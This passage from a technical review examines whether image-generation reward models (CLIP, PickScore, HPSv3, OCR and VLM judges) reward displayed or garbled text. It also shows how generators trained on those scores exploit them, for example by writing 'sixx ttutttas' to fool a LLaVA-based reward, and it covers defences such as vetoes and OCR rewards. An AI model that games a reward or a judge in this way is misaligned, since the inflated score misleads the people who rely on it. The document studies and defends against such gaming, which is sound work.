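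More recent datasets should contain more legible text. The Arena votes cover over 100 generators and run from April 2025 to June 2026. *HPSv3++* (2026) notes that HPSv3 learned from the output of earlier generators, and introduces a dataset of 212,000 examples made with the newer Qwen-Image. More legible text does not guarantee that a scorer learns to ignore prompt words displayed without being requested, because the images in a training pair must also differ in whether they display such words.

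Researchers could check this by running OCR software on the pictures in a preference dataset. For each pair, they could count how many more prompt words ($\Delta m$) and other words ($\Delta o$) the first picture displays than the second, and fit

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(\beta_1\,\Delta m + \beta_2\,\Delta o + \beta_3\,\Delta r),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in some separate measure of picture quality. Fitted only to prompts that do not request text, $\beta_1$ would estimate how people react to unrequested prompt words. The number of pairs with a nonzero $\Delta m$ would also show how often training had a chance to correct the bonus. The estimate would still be rough, because pictures with lettering may differ in other ways, such as looking like posters.

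### Scorers that do not compare two vectors

ImageReward could also reward displayed prompt words, since its BLIP backbone learns to recognise text from web images containing it. Its cross-attention might help it distinguish the word "cat" from a picture of a cat, or might only help it find the matching letters. ImageReward's training data put more emphasis on matching the prompt than Pick-a-Pic's did, but a written prompt word could look like a match.

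VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" to the question "Does this figure show '[prompt]'?" If the prompt is "a cat" and the image shows only a windowsill with the words "a cat" painted beside it, the question is ambiguous, because the image does show the quoted words. A capable model will probably interpret the question as being about an animal, but the words could still raise the score from, say, 5% to 20% without changing the most likely answer.

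HPSv3 and the Arena reward model are trained on human choices to convert a vision-language model's internal features into a score. They don't use a written question, so there is no question wording that could be ambiguous. Their backbones can read, and the added output layer could learn to raise or lower the score when an image displays the prompt's words. HPSv3 became much worse than its original model at rejecting incorrect descriptions, so the original model's ability to tell words from objects may not stop HPSv3 from favouring such images.

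Prompt-likelihood rewards have perhaps the most obvious route to a bonus. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, show a vision-language model the image and the request "Describe this image in detail", then measure how probable the original prompt is as the answer. For a prompt $c$ with $|c|$ tokens (words or pieces of words), an image $x$ and a request $r$, the reward is

$$R(x,c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|}\log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, r).$$

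Each term is the log probability of the next token given the image and the correct preceding tokens. If the whole prompt appears in the image, the model can copy it. In a made-up example, copying raises the average log probability from −1.5 to −0.3, so the typical probability per token rises from 22% to 74%. The model might normally begin its description with "The image contains the words", which would make the first token of the prompt less likely. After a few correct tokens, though, the preceding text would strongly indicate that the answer is repeating the words in the image.

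PromptEcho's training captions typically have 200 to 400 words, too many to write legibly on most pictures. A short prompt would be much easier to exploit, and displaying a few distinctive words of a long one might still raise the reward. *PromptEcho* reports no test of either possibility, but it reports that the reward can respond to requested text. When the researchers changed the request to a transcription task and scored the required wording on advertising posters, the share of posters with fully correct text rose from 68% to 75%.

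PromptEcho also did better than asking the same model for a written score, partly because the model often gave different pictures of one prompt the same score. A small bonus for displaying a prompt word would often disappear in such coarse scores. But Hwang and colleagues found that average scores were higher when the instruction was written on the image, so coarse scoring doesn't reliably remove the effect.

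### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing test needs several versions of the same scene that differ only in a small area. It should include both prompts that request writing and prompts that don't.

| Version | "A cat on a windowsill" | "A shop door with a sign reading OPEN" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt word | CAT | OPEN |
| Unrelated word | BUS | LAMP |
| Scrambled word | TCA | PNEO |
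| Blank patch | Empty patch | Empty sign |

For the windowsill scene, researchers would compare CAT with BUS to see whether the scorer favours the prompt word, with TCA to see whether spelling matters, and with the blank patch to see whether displaying the word raises the score. They should also score the unedited picture to measure any drop caused by the patch itself. Each word should serve as the prompt word for one scene and as the unrelated word for another, so that one unusually recognisable word cannot produce the result alone.

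Researchers need the shop door scene to interpret a null result. If adding CAT to the windowsill doesn't change the score, but OPEN on the door scores clearly higher than LAMP and PNEO, the scorer can read and has learned not to reward unrequested words. If the lettering makes no difference in either scene, the scorer may be unable to read text of that size, so researchers should vary the size. They should also test scenes with and without the cat, because the word might compensate for a missing cat or add to the score when one is already there.

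OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 should go through the same test, since *ReNO* (2024) lists it as the backbone for CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2. If the cosine bonus were 0.020 for OpenCLIP and 0.002 for PickScore, preference training would be the likely reason for the difference. The comparison should use cosines as well as final scores, because models with different temperature factors could turn the same cosine gap into different score gaps.

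People would also need to choose between the edited pictures without seeing the scores. If 60% of them preferred the picture with CAT on it, a modest bonus for that picture would match their preference, even though the prompt didn't ask for the word. The error would be the difference between the share predicted to prefer that picture and the share who actually did.

The test could detect a bonus of 0.005 with only 200 scenes, because the standard error would be about 0.0014 if the paired cosine differences had a standard deviation of 0.02. Researchers have already done similar tests for other features. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that when the colour saturation of 20 photographs was varied, ImageReward's score rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. Abdel Magid and colleagues used PickScore, HPS, ImageReward, VQAScore and CLIP to compare scores for sets of pictures that differed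 mainly in a person's apparent race or gender. Replacing those pictures with the lettered scenes would require little new software.

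## How scorers judge legible and garbled lettering

The proposed experiment includes scrambled words because a scorer might rate a misspelled sign almost as highly as a correct one. A sign can also be spelled correctly but contain a badly drawn letter. CLIP's training does little to make it sensitive to either mistake. Text-recognition software catches misspellings, but it often reads a malformed letter as the correct one.

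### Why a CLIP score may tolerate misspelling

CLIP's text encoder receives the prompt as numbers, which a tokenizer takes from a fixed list. A common word such as "open" probably has its own entry in the list, while a string such as "opne" has to be assembled from pieces. The numbers contain no spelling, so a small typing error can give the encoder quite different input. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) attacks the text encoder with captions that mention a "griezly bear" or a "woma2", and argues that CLIP needs a more robust text encoder.

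When a reward model scores a misspelled sign, however, the mistake is in the image rather than the prompt. The prompt's vector stays the same regardless of the sign's spelling, so the score can change only if the image encoder produces different vectors for images of OPNE and OPEN.

Low resolution makes it harder to tell legible lettering from garbled lettering. ViT-H/14, the encoder behind HPSv2 and probably PickScore, divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. If the word OPEN takes up a quarter of the picture's width, each letter is about as wide as one patch, and swapping the last two letters changes only a handful of patches. In ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide, the whole word spans about two patches, though the encoder can still use detail within a patch.

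CLIP's training loss also barely penalises it for overlooking misspellings. Recognising the word on a sign as roughly "OPEN" rules out almost as many wrong captions as reading it exactly, because hardly any captions contain "opne". Lettering on the web is often curved, decorated or partly hidden, while the caption has the ordinary spelling, so training probably makes CLIP more likely to match imperfect lettering to the correct word.

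CLIP picks up a good deal about spelling. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* reports a model that picked the right word for 69.4% of cropped photographs when choosing from 1,000 candidates, and for 63.0% when choosing from all 1,772 words in the dataset. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. But most of the wrong candidates presumably differed from the right word by several letters, so these results don't show whether CLIP can distinguish OPEN from OPNE.

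The other evidence suggests that scores fall gradually as more letters are wrong. Replacing every letter in the TikZ figures lowered most systems' scores by about half or more. OpenAI's "-ing" neuron generally responded less as more letters changed. If the whole encoder behaves like that neuron, lettering that reads OPNE would still get much of the score that OPEN gets.

Direct tests of CLIP on misspelled lettering are hard to find, but one would be simple to run. For the prompt $p$ = "open", researchers could draw OPEN, OPNE and the unrelated word LAMP in the same font and compute

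$$r = \frac{s(p, \text{OPNE}) - s(p, \text{LAMP})}{s(p, \text{OPEN}) - s(p, \text{LAMP})}.$$

A value near 1 would mean that the scorer rates the misspelling OPNE almost as highly as the correct spelling, and a value near 0 that it rates OPNE about the same as an unrelated word. Repeating the measurement for thousands of words, with swapped, missing and replaced letters, would show which mistakes barely lower the score.

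### Comparing general scores with the accuracy of the text

Sampaio, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TypeScore*, compared CLIPScore with human judgements of rendered text. They wrote 118 instructions, each with a quotation to display (about 12 words on average), and collected images from DALL-E 3, Ideogram and two versions of Stable Diffusion. For 472 pairs of images, three to five people judged which image's text was closer to the quotation.

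TypeScore, which transcribes the text in an image and compares it with the request, agreed with these judgements significantly better than CLIPScore did. CLIPScore can distinguish generators when one is much better than another, but it could not distinguish the stronger generators by how accurately they rendered text. Sampaio and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image vector loses the detail needed to do this.

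*Type-R* (2024) describes a system that corrects typos in generated images. Its images had lower CLIP scores than those of TextDiffuser, an older generator specialised in text, but a GPT model rated Type-R's images higher for both graphic design and match with the prompt. TextDiffuser tends to produce simple backgrounds and plain text, which may explain its higher CLIP scores. However, the researchers did not test this, and TextDiffuser had no such advantage over newer generators in the next comparison.

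In *TextAlign*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three generators to render text more accurately, then checked the text with OCR and rated the images with several general scorers. The table includes Qwen-Image, which they did not train, and one of the two training methods they tried. An image counts as correct only if its set of words exactly matches the requested set.

| Generator | Correct text | CLIPScore | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
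|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 10.2% | 31.04 | 0.682 | 21.12 | 10.60 |
| After text training | 13.1% | 31.09 | 0.685 | 21.12 | 10.63 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 16.7% | 29.38 | 0.744 | 21.41 | 11.84 |
| After text training | 20.4% | 29.65 | 0.724 | 21.41 | 11.88 |
| Qwen-Image | 47.2% | 31.41 | 0.915 | 21.54 | 11.65 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 52.8% | 31.36 | 0.926 | 21.54 | 12.16 |
| After text training | 56.5% | 31.47 | 0.928 | 21.55 | 12.13 |

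HPSv3 gives FLUX a higher score than Qwen-Image, even though all the prompts ask for text and Qwen-Image renders it correctly almost three times as often. PickScore favours Qwen-Image by only 0.13, which on its usual scale corresponds to a predicted preference of about 53%. The generators also differ in style and composition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

Comparing each generator with its own trained versions removes some of those differences. The two training methods give six such comparisons, and the words became more accurate in all of them. CLIPScore also rose every time, by 0.03 to 0.27. ImageReward rose in two and fell in four. PickScore rose in two, fell in one and stayed the same in three, while HPSv3 rose in three and fell in three.

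Preference-trained scorers therefore did not consistently give higher scores to images with better text. CLIPScore rose slightly but regularly, which might mean that CLIP recognises requested words and that preference training weakens this response. The evidence is thin, because the text improved only modestly and training may also have changed the images in other ways.

People in a user study did notice a difference, giving the text-trained versions in the table more votes than the originals both for correct text and for how naturally the text fitted the picture. Cui and colleagues present the nearly unchanged general scores as a welcome sign that text training did not damage the images.

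*UltraText Bench* (2026) argues that ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore can favour an attractive image with incorrect text because their training does not require them to transcribe it. It does not measure how often this happens, but it shows that clearer lettering can come with less accurate text. On its 432 prompts, Z-Image-Turbo scored 3.81 points higher than Z-Image-Base for clarity but 14.76 points lower for fidelity to the requested text. A scorer that responds mainly to clear lettering would therefore rank Z-Image-Turbo higher, despite its less accurate text.

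Developers already compensate for this weakness. The reward system in *MammothModa2* (2025) uses HPSv3 for human preference and adds a separate OCR reward for prompts that ask for text.

General scorers may also fail to penalise badly drawn letters, but the available evidence is only suggestive because it concerns general structural faults, not lettering. In the artifact test by Hong and colleagues, HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing given a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. ImageReward did so in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. The LAION aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%, so it usually scored the flawed picture higher.

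UnifiedReward, which is built on a vision-language model, reached 65% but gave both pictures the same score in 92 of the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues' own scorer reached 80% by prompting a vision-language model specifically about unrealistic artifacts. They had refined the question on about 200 labelled images, so the 80% may be too high if those images overlap with the test pairs.

### Scoring a transcription

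The usual alternative is to transcribe the text and compare it with the request. If $N_t$ is the number of characters in the requested text and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the transcription into that text, the OCR string-match score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{N_e}{N_t}.$$

Turning OPNE into OPEN takes two replacements, so $S = 1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. OPEM scores 0.75 and LAMP scores 0. If the sign reads OPEN but the E is deformed, the software may still transcribe it as OPEN, in which case the score is 1. Extra writing can push the score below zero. For example, "OPEN OPEN" has five surplus characters, including the space, and scores −0.25 unless the developer sets a minimum of zero.

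This score depends on the accuracy of the transcription. Sampaio and colleagues had people transcribe 590 generated images and compared the results with transcriptions from several automatic readers. The average normalised edit distance was 0.650 for OCR software and 0.315 for GPT-4o, where zero means an exact match. OCR software often missed the main text or added stray symbols. The vision-language models tended to correct the image's mistakes, although they were instructed to preserve typos.

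Such corrections bias the score upwards. If a judge reads OPNE as OPEN, the score rises from 0.5 to 1. Sampaio and colleagues point out that this can make the automatic transcription closer to the requested text than a human transcription, so a high string-match score does not show that the judge reads accurately. Giving GPT-4o the OCR output as well did not help; the distance was then 0.355.

A likelihood reward doesn't require transcribing the text in the image, but it may have the same problem. In *PromptEcho*, Liu and colleagues concede that their reward may be ineffective where the vision-language model cannot recognise subtle text errors. If the image shows OPNE, the model may still assign a high probability to OPEN because that is the usual spelling.

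### TextPecker and malformed characters

*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that OCR systems and vision-language judges are poor at noticing malformed characters. Both use their knowledge of language to complete damaged words, and they often skip text that is too blurred or distorted to read. Completing damaged words can inflate the string-match score. Skipping unreadable text can also inflate it, but only if the prompt didn't ask for that text, because missing requested text lowers the score.

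To train a better reader, Zhu and colleagues assembled 1.4 million examples, some of whole images and some of single text regions. About 690,000 came from image generators and were annotated by people. The annotators started from an OCR transcription and put a special marker wherever blurring, warping, missing strokes or extra marks made a character hard to recognise. They used a separate placeholder for any word whose letters had merged too badly to count.

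The remaining examples were synthetic. A program produced normal text and also deleted, swapped or inserted strokes in Chinese characters to create errors that were rare in the annotated images. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, to transcribe text with these markers.

Their test asks how many malformed characters an image contains. An answer counts as correct if it is between 70% and about 143% of the annotators' count, so if they counted ten, any answer from 7 to 14 is correct. The first two columns of figures give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The last column gives recall on an ordinary reading task.

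| Reader | Malformed characters, English | Malformed characters, Chinese | Ordinary reading, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 | 0.556 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.807 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.759 |
| TextPecker, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.918 |
| TextPecker, from InternVL3-8B | 0.870 | 0.927 | 0.944 |

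The other two OCR systems in the study also scored zero in English. The test's design partly explains this, because ordinary OCR software has no symbol for "malformed E". The vision-language models were told to mark such characters, but only TextPecker had been trained on the annotators' standard for what counts as malformed. The general models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that developers should not rely on a model without this training to find badly drawn letters.

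TextPecker was less reliable on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which was not used to generate its training data. TextPecker's F1 score was 0.752 on ordinary text and 0.571 on extremely stylised fonts, where deliberate decoration can look like a mistake.

The TextPecker reward has separate terms for wording and shape. The wording term $S_E$ pairs each requested word with the most similar rendered word, adds up their normalised edit distances and penalises words left without a partner. The shape term is

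$$S_Q = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - 5\,\frac{N_a}{N_P}\right)\right),$$

where $N_a$ is the number of malformed characters and $N_P$ is the number of characters in the image's text. The factor of 5 makes rare mistakes more costly: one malformed character out of twenty lowers $S_Q$ to 0.75. The reward is the average of the two terms.

For a well-drawn OPNE, the wording term is 0.5 and the shape term is 1, so the reward is 0.75. For OPEN with a deformed E, TextPecker writes a marker in place of the E, which lowers the wording term to 0.75. One malformed character out of four also reduces the shape term to zero, so the reward is 0.375. On a short sign, a malformed letter therefore lowers the reward more than a misspelling does, and a developer who cares most about spelling might choose a smaller factor.

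Zhu and colleagues also used the reward to train FLUX. Before this training, about 33% of the characters in FLUX's text were malformed, as measured with TextPecker itself on 314 English prompts. Training with an ordinary OCR reward reduced this to 2.4%, and training with TextPecker's full reward reduced it to 1.2%. OCR therefore gives a useful signal about letter shape, presumably because it cannot read the worst letters. TextPecker mainly helps with the remaining mistakes.

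Using the same model as reward and judge also favours generators trained with it. In one comparison using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the TextPecker reward produced higher word accuracy than the OCR reward on the benchmark's own measure (0.596 compared with 0.513), but TextPecker's wording score gave the opposite order (0.593 compared with 0.671). Zhu and colleagues take such disagreements as a sign that OCR overestimates the quality of malformed text. TextPecker could also be wrong, and human transcriptions would be needed to tell which measure is more accurate.

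### Separating kinds of mistake

TextAlign's reward instead uses a vision-language model to check for eight defects. The model checks the whole image for a lack of readable text and for any badly distorted letters. It then checks for missing, extra and replaced words, and for missing, extra and replaced characters. The reward is the share of the eight defects that the model does not find.

The rewards rank the three versions of the sign differently, even if every judge sees what it is supposed to see:

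| Sign | OCR string match | TextAlign | TextPecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN, well drawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OPNE, well drawn | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| OPEN with a deformed E that OCR still reads | 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

TextAlign treats OPNE as a replaced word because two characters are wrong. The replaced word counts as one defect, and so does the deformed E. TextAlign's yes-or-no answers record whether a kind of mistake occurs but not how often, so a menu with one missing letter gets the same reward as a menu with a letter missing from every line.

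The answer about distorted letters may also be unreliable. TextAlign normally uses Qwen3.5-9B without extra training, and TextPecker's results for the older Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that such models miss most malformed characters. Cui and colleagues' OCR measurements cannot resolve this doubt, because OCR also misses malformed characters. Their user study is better evidence that the text improved, but it does not distinguish better letter shapes from better spelling.

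FLUX lost most of its improvement when Cui and colleagues removed any one of the three levels from the reward used in training. Its F1 score for words rose from 0.532 to 0.583 with the full reward, but only to between 0.536 and 0.543 with a level missing. This supports using all three levels, although variation between training runs could partly explain why the drop was so sharp each time. The pattern was weaker for Z-Image-Turbo.

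Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TextRefine*, argue that a string-level score misses any defect that leaves the recognised character unchanged. Their system edits text in product posters. For replacing a single Chinese character, they use the probability that the OCR model assigns to the correct character, instead of asking only whether it is the model's final answer:

$$R_{\text{glyph}} = \max_{t} P_{t}(y^\star),$$

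where $y^\star$ is the requested character and $t$ runs over the positions that the OCR model reads. If a missing stroke lowers this probability from 0.98 to 0.70, the model may still choose the right character, but the reward falls. Unlike TextPecker's markers, this needs no new annotations.

The measured advantage is small. On 200 rare characters, accuracy was 69.5% before this training, 73.0% with a yes-or-no OCR reward and 76.0% with the graded one. The difference between the two rewards is six characters, and the main results table lists only 74.5% for the graded version. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with PaddleOCR-v5, the same recogniser that supplied the reward, so the test cannot show whether characters PaddleOCR already read correctly became better formed.

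TextRefine scores newly inserted text by comparing the requested string with the transcription, and gives full marks for similarity whenever either contains the other. This presumably allows for OCR software that splits a line into pieces, but it could also hide mistakes. As the formula is written, a sign that reads only OPE would get the same similarity score as one that reads OPEN.

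## What image generators write when they are trained to raise a score

Training an image generator to raise a biased score changes the generator itself, so it can make a rare behaviour common. Using the score to rank finished pictures only selects among those the generator already makes. Researchers have seen generators add unrequested text during training to raise a score and lose the ability to render text properly, but the clearest cases don't involve a CLIP-based score.

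### How training amplifies a small bonus

Many training methods reward a generator for high scores and penalise it for drifting away from its original version. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the original generator produces picture $x$ for prompt $c$, $r(x,c)$ the score, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, give the ideal result of such training as

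$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a generator writes a prompt word on 1% of its pictures, and the word adds $\delta$ to the score. If the pictures with and without the word otherwise score alike, the share with the word after ideal training is

$$\frac{0.01\, e^{\delta/\beta}}{0.01\, e^{\delta/\beta} + 0.99}.$$

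Suppose the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the bonus $\delta$ is 0.5. Choosing the better of two random pictures raises the share of pictures with the word from 1% to about 1.3%, and choosing the best of a hundred raises it to about 3%. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 60%, because it multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, and developers often stop early. Even so, a bonus that hardly affects a ranking can have a large effect on a generator.

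A stronger penalty for drifting may only delay the problem. Liang and colleagues compared training with and without such a penalty and found that it slowed the rise in reward, but the pictures had similar faults at similar rewards.

A generator can also apply what it learns on some prompts to others. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one generator on many prompts about animals doing human activities. The original generator never succeeded at some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so there were no successful images to reinforce for those prompts. It still improved on them because of what it learned from the other prompts. Similarly, a generator that learns to write words on posters could begin writing them on other kinds of pictures, where it previously wrote none.

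### Pictures made by following CLIP's gradient

The first widely used way of optimising pictures for CLIP involved no training of the generator. It was called CLIP guidance, and *frank's image generation model, explained*, a blog post about an image generator for a Tumblr bot, describes how it worked. A generator such as VQGAN turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$. CLIP scores the picture against the prompt $p$, and the derivative of the score indicates how to change $z$. The program takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process:

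$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z\, s(p, G(z)),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step.

VQGAN does not receive the prompt, so the prompt can affect the image only through CLIP's score. If a legible prompt word appears in the image, CLIP's gradient almost certainly caused it. The evidence is less clear for generators that receive the prompt directly, because they might produce one of its words for another reason.

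According to *StepX-OPD* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau found that CLIP-guided methods given a one-word prompt wrote that word in the image. *StepX-OPD* also describes SpectralCLIP, a 2024 method that suppresses such text by masking part of CLIP's representation.

The blog post, by contrast, says that the text-conditioned generators of the time wrote text only occasionally and in a very limited way. Both accounts can be right, because lettering can match the whole of a one-word prompt but only part of a longer one. The blog post is also about making a generator write any text the user chooses, which is much harder than getting it to write one familiar word, and it describes an attempt that failed even with CLIP fine-tuned for the task. It remains unclear how often prompt words appeared in images generated from ordinary prompts.

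The procedure itself made it difficult to produce words in images, because simply following CLIP's gradient tends to raise the score without producing the requested picture. In *FuseDream* (2021), a small change to the pixels gave a photograph a much higher CLIP score but left it looking almost identical. In another test, the researchers tried to turn a picture of a dog into a cat by maximising the score. The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog.

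To avoid this, people who used CLIP guidance scored many randomly altered copies of each picture, perhaps 32, and averaged the derivatives. One common alteration blacked out everything except a random rectangle, so CLIP often received only a fragment of any word. A reward model normally scores the whole picture, which makes a complete word easier to recognise. So the rarity of text under CLIP guidance is weak evidence that generators trained on a CLIP-based score will rarely produce it.

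*FuseDream* also shows that tiny changes to the pixels can raise the CLIP score, so a rising score doesn't prove that a generator has started putting words in its images. Researchers have to check the images for words.

### "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles

Black and colleagues found that an image generator compensated for drawing the wrong number of animals by adding writing to the picture. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they trained with a reward based on LLaVA, a vision-language model. LLaVA described each picture in words, and BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, compared the description with the prompt.

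BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. The reward was its recall version, which for a prompt $p$ and a description $d$ is

$$R(p,d) = \frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{i \in p}\max_{j \in d}\, e_i \cdot e_j,$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are vectors of length 1. The formula matches each word of the prompt with the most similar word in the description. For the prompt "six turtles", a description that mentions six turtles gets a high reward. It makes no difference whether LLaVA counted the turtles or read the number.

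When the researchers trained the generator on prompts that named a number of animals, it began writing text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals. In their published example, "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles. They describe this as a typographic attack on LLaVA.

This is a good example of prompt words appearing in an image when the prompt did not ask for writing, although they are badly garbled. An OCR check would barely match "ttutttas" to "turtles". But the picture already showed turtles, so only the number was missing, and "sixx" is close to "six".

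The connection to CLIP is indirect. Black and colleagues don't name LLaVA's image encoder, but it probably came from OpenAI's CLIP, as it did in the later LLaVA models in Westerhoff and colleagues' sticky-note test. LLaVA's language model turned the image features into a description, and the reward never used a cosine between CLIP vectors. The weakness could come from CLIP's sensitivity to written text, LLaVA's poor counting, or both.

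One picture shows that training can produce this kind of writing, but not how often it does. To confirm that the letters raised the reward, the researchers would have had to erase them and score the picture again.

Black and colleagues also trained a generator with ImageReward on four prompts. For "four wolves in the park", the LAION aesthetic predictor's score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimisation. They don't report added lettering in that experiment, even though the prompt includes a number.

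### Garbled text in the Arena study

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Ban and colleagues, who trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. In the first stage, they combined three rewards:

- A preference reward came from either PickScore or their own Arena reward model.
- A faithfulness reward measured how much of the requested content a vision-language model found in the picture, using a checklist of yes-or-no questions.
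- A constraint reward used a similar checklist to discourage unrequested additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence.

The researchers then examined 205 failures of their best first-stage generator and found two recurring faults. The generator produced garbled or unrequested text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a different style. In their example of the first fault, the trained generator put strings of meaningless letters on a napkin, although the prompt requested no text. They don't say how many of the 205 failures showed each fault.

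Ban and colleagues also don't say which preference reward they used to train this generator, but it was almost certainly the Arena reward model. The version trained with that model won 64.2% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2, while the PickScore version won 58.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the pictures for 1,000 prompts, comparing them in both orders. The confidence intervals also support this conclusion, because the best first-stage generator clearly lost on 204 prompts, and an interval calculated from that number matches the width of the published one for the Arena version but not for the PickScore version.

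The Arena reward model is built on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, so the fault can't be attributed to a CLIP-based reward, even though the same study included PickScore. Ban and colleagues don't name the reward models they found could encourage garbled text.

The other two rewards may also have contributed. For example, if one checklist item is whether a logo has science-related elements, the judge might mark it yes because of a few letters that resemble a formula. Counting the text in pictures from generators trained on each reward separately would help identify the cause.

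The study also doesn't show that the added strings repeated words from the prompts. Meaningless letters on a napkin are unlikely to raise the score by matching prompt words, though "sixx" shows that a misspelling sometimes might. They could instead raise it by adding realistic detail. When the researchers trained on the Arena reward alone, the pictures drifted towards generic embellishment, which could include writing on objects.

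FLUX.2 already tended to produce garbled text. Its official instructions for rewriting prompts warn that the model generates gibberish unless the prompt supplies the wording for objects such as signs, labels and screens. Ban and colleagues used these instructions to expand their evaluation prompts. The rewriting may therefore have added requests for text, but this doesn't explain why the letters were garbled, or why the trained version did worse than the original model, which also received the rewritten prompts.

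### Cancelling the reward for garbled text

In the second stage, Ban and colleagues trained another version with detectors for the two faults. For text, they asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each picture was free of garbled, misspelled or meaningless text, and of text accidentally repeated many times. If the picture failed, they cancelled any positive preference reward. With $z$ as the preference reward relative to the average of the current batch, the new reward was

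$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0),$$

where $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault that matters for the prompt and 0 otherwise.

A picture's preference reward of 1.2 stays at 1.2 if its text is clean and drops to zero if its text is garbled. A below-average picture with a reward of $-0.5$ stays at $-0.5$ in either case. The generator therefore cannot raise its reward just by avoiding text that the detector flags as garbled.

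This detector checks the quality of the writing, not whether the prompt asked for it, so a neat "CAT" painted beside an empty windowsill would pass. The constraint checklist might catch the word, because it includes a general question about unrequested objects and decorative details, but that question applied to only 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts. For most prompts, an image could still have received a higher score for neatly displaying a word from the prompt, despite both safeguards.

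The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won against the original FLUX.2, according to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Training | With the Arena reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| All three rewards | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| All three rewards and the veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| All three rewards, with detector results as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
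| Average of the weights with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto hardly changed the overall win rate. The small differences in the table are well within the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the Arena version was 61.7% to 66.6% without the veto and 60.9% to 66.0% with it. A second judge, GPT-5.4, slightly favoured the veto for the Arena version but not for PickScore.

The reasons for winning did change. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it, and better faithfulness to the prompt accounted for 16% with the veto and 9% without it. If these percentages refer to clear wins, of which the Arena versions had about 500 each, clean text decided roughly 45 comparisons with the veto and 15 without it. This suggests that the veto improved the text, but the researchers don't report how often text was garbled with and without it.

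Adding the detector results as a separate reward worked much worse than the veto. Ban and colleagues don't explain why, but they had designed the veto to avoid giving the generator a new target to exploit. With an added reward, for example, a generator could raise its score by making plain pictures with no text. The comparison changed how both detectors were used, so the photorealism detector could be responsible for part of the difference. Each result also comes from a single training run.

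Averaging the weights of the versions with and without the veto gave the best results. The two versions failed on different prompts, with only 92 clear losses in common. Arena users also preferred the averaged version, which had a rating of 1,202, compared with 1,190 for the first-stage version and 1,133 for the original.

### When training damages requested text

Training against these rewards can also make a generator worse at writing what the prompt requests. Ban and colleagues found this with Ideogram 4, a generator known for its typography. They therefore added an OCR reward to all the Ideogram 4 experiments whose results they report. A vision-language model transcribed the text without access to the prompt, and each requested string received

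$$0.5E + 0.3P + 0.2R.$$

Here $E$ is 1 if the exact string appears anywhere in the transcription and 0 otherwise, $P$ measures partial similarity, and $R$ is the share of the string's words or word pieces that appear in the transcription.

If a sign should read OPEN but reads OPNE, $E$ is zero, and $R$ is also zero if the system treats OPEN as a single piece. With a partial similarity of 0.5, the sign would then score 0.15 out of 1, so an exact match scores far higher than a near miss. But the researchers skipped this reward for prompts that requested no text, so it did not discourage unrequested words.

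Combined with the checklists and the Arena reward model, this training produced pictures that beat the original Ideogram 4 in 55.3% of comparisons. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking and didn't add the veto. The OCR reward may have helped prevent garbled text, but Ideogram 4 was already good at rendering text. Without the checklists, the version trained with the Arena reward model and the OCR reward won only 26.6% of comparisons.

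### Generators trained on PickScore, HPSv2 or CLIP score alone

Training a generator on one CLIP-based score at a time tests more directly whether that score favours images that display the prompt's words. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) reports results for versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that were each trained on a single reward. Training started from the generator without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image.

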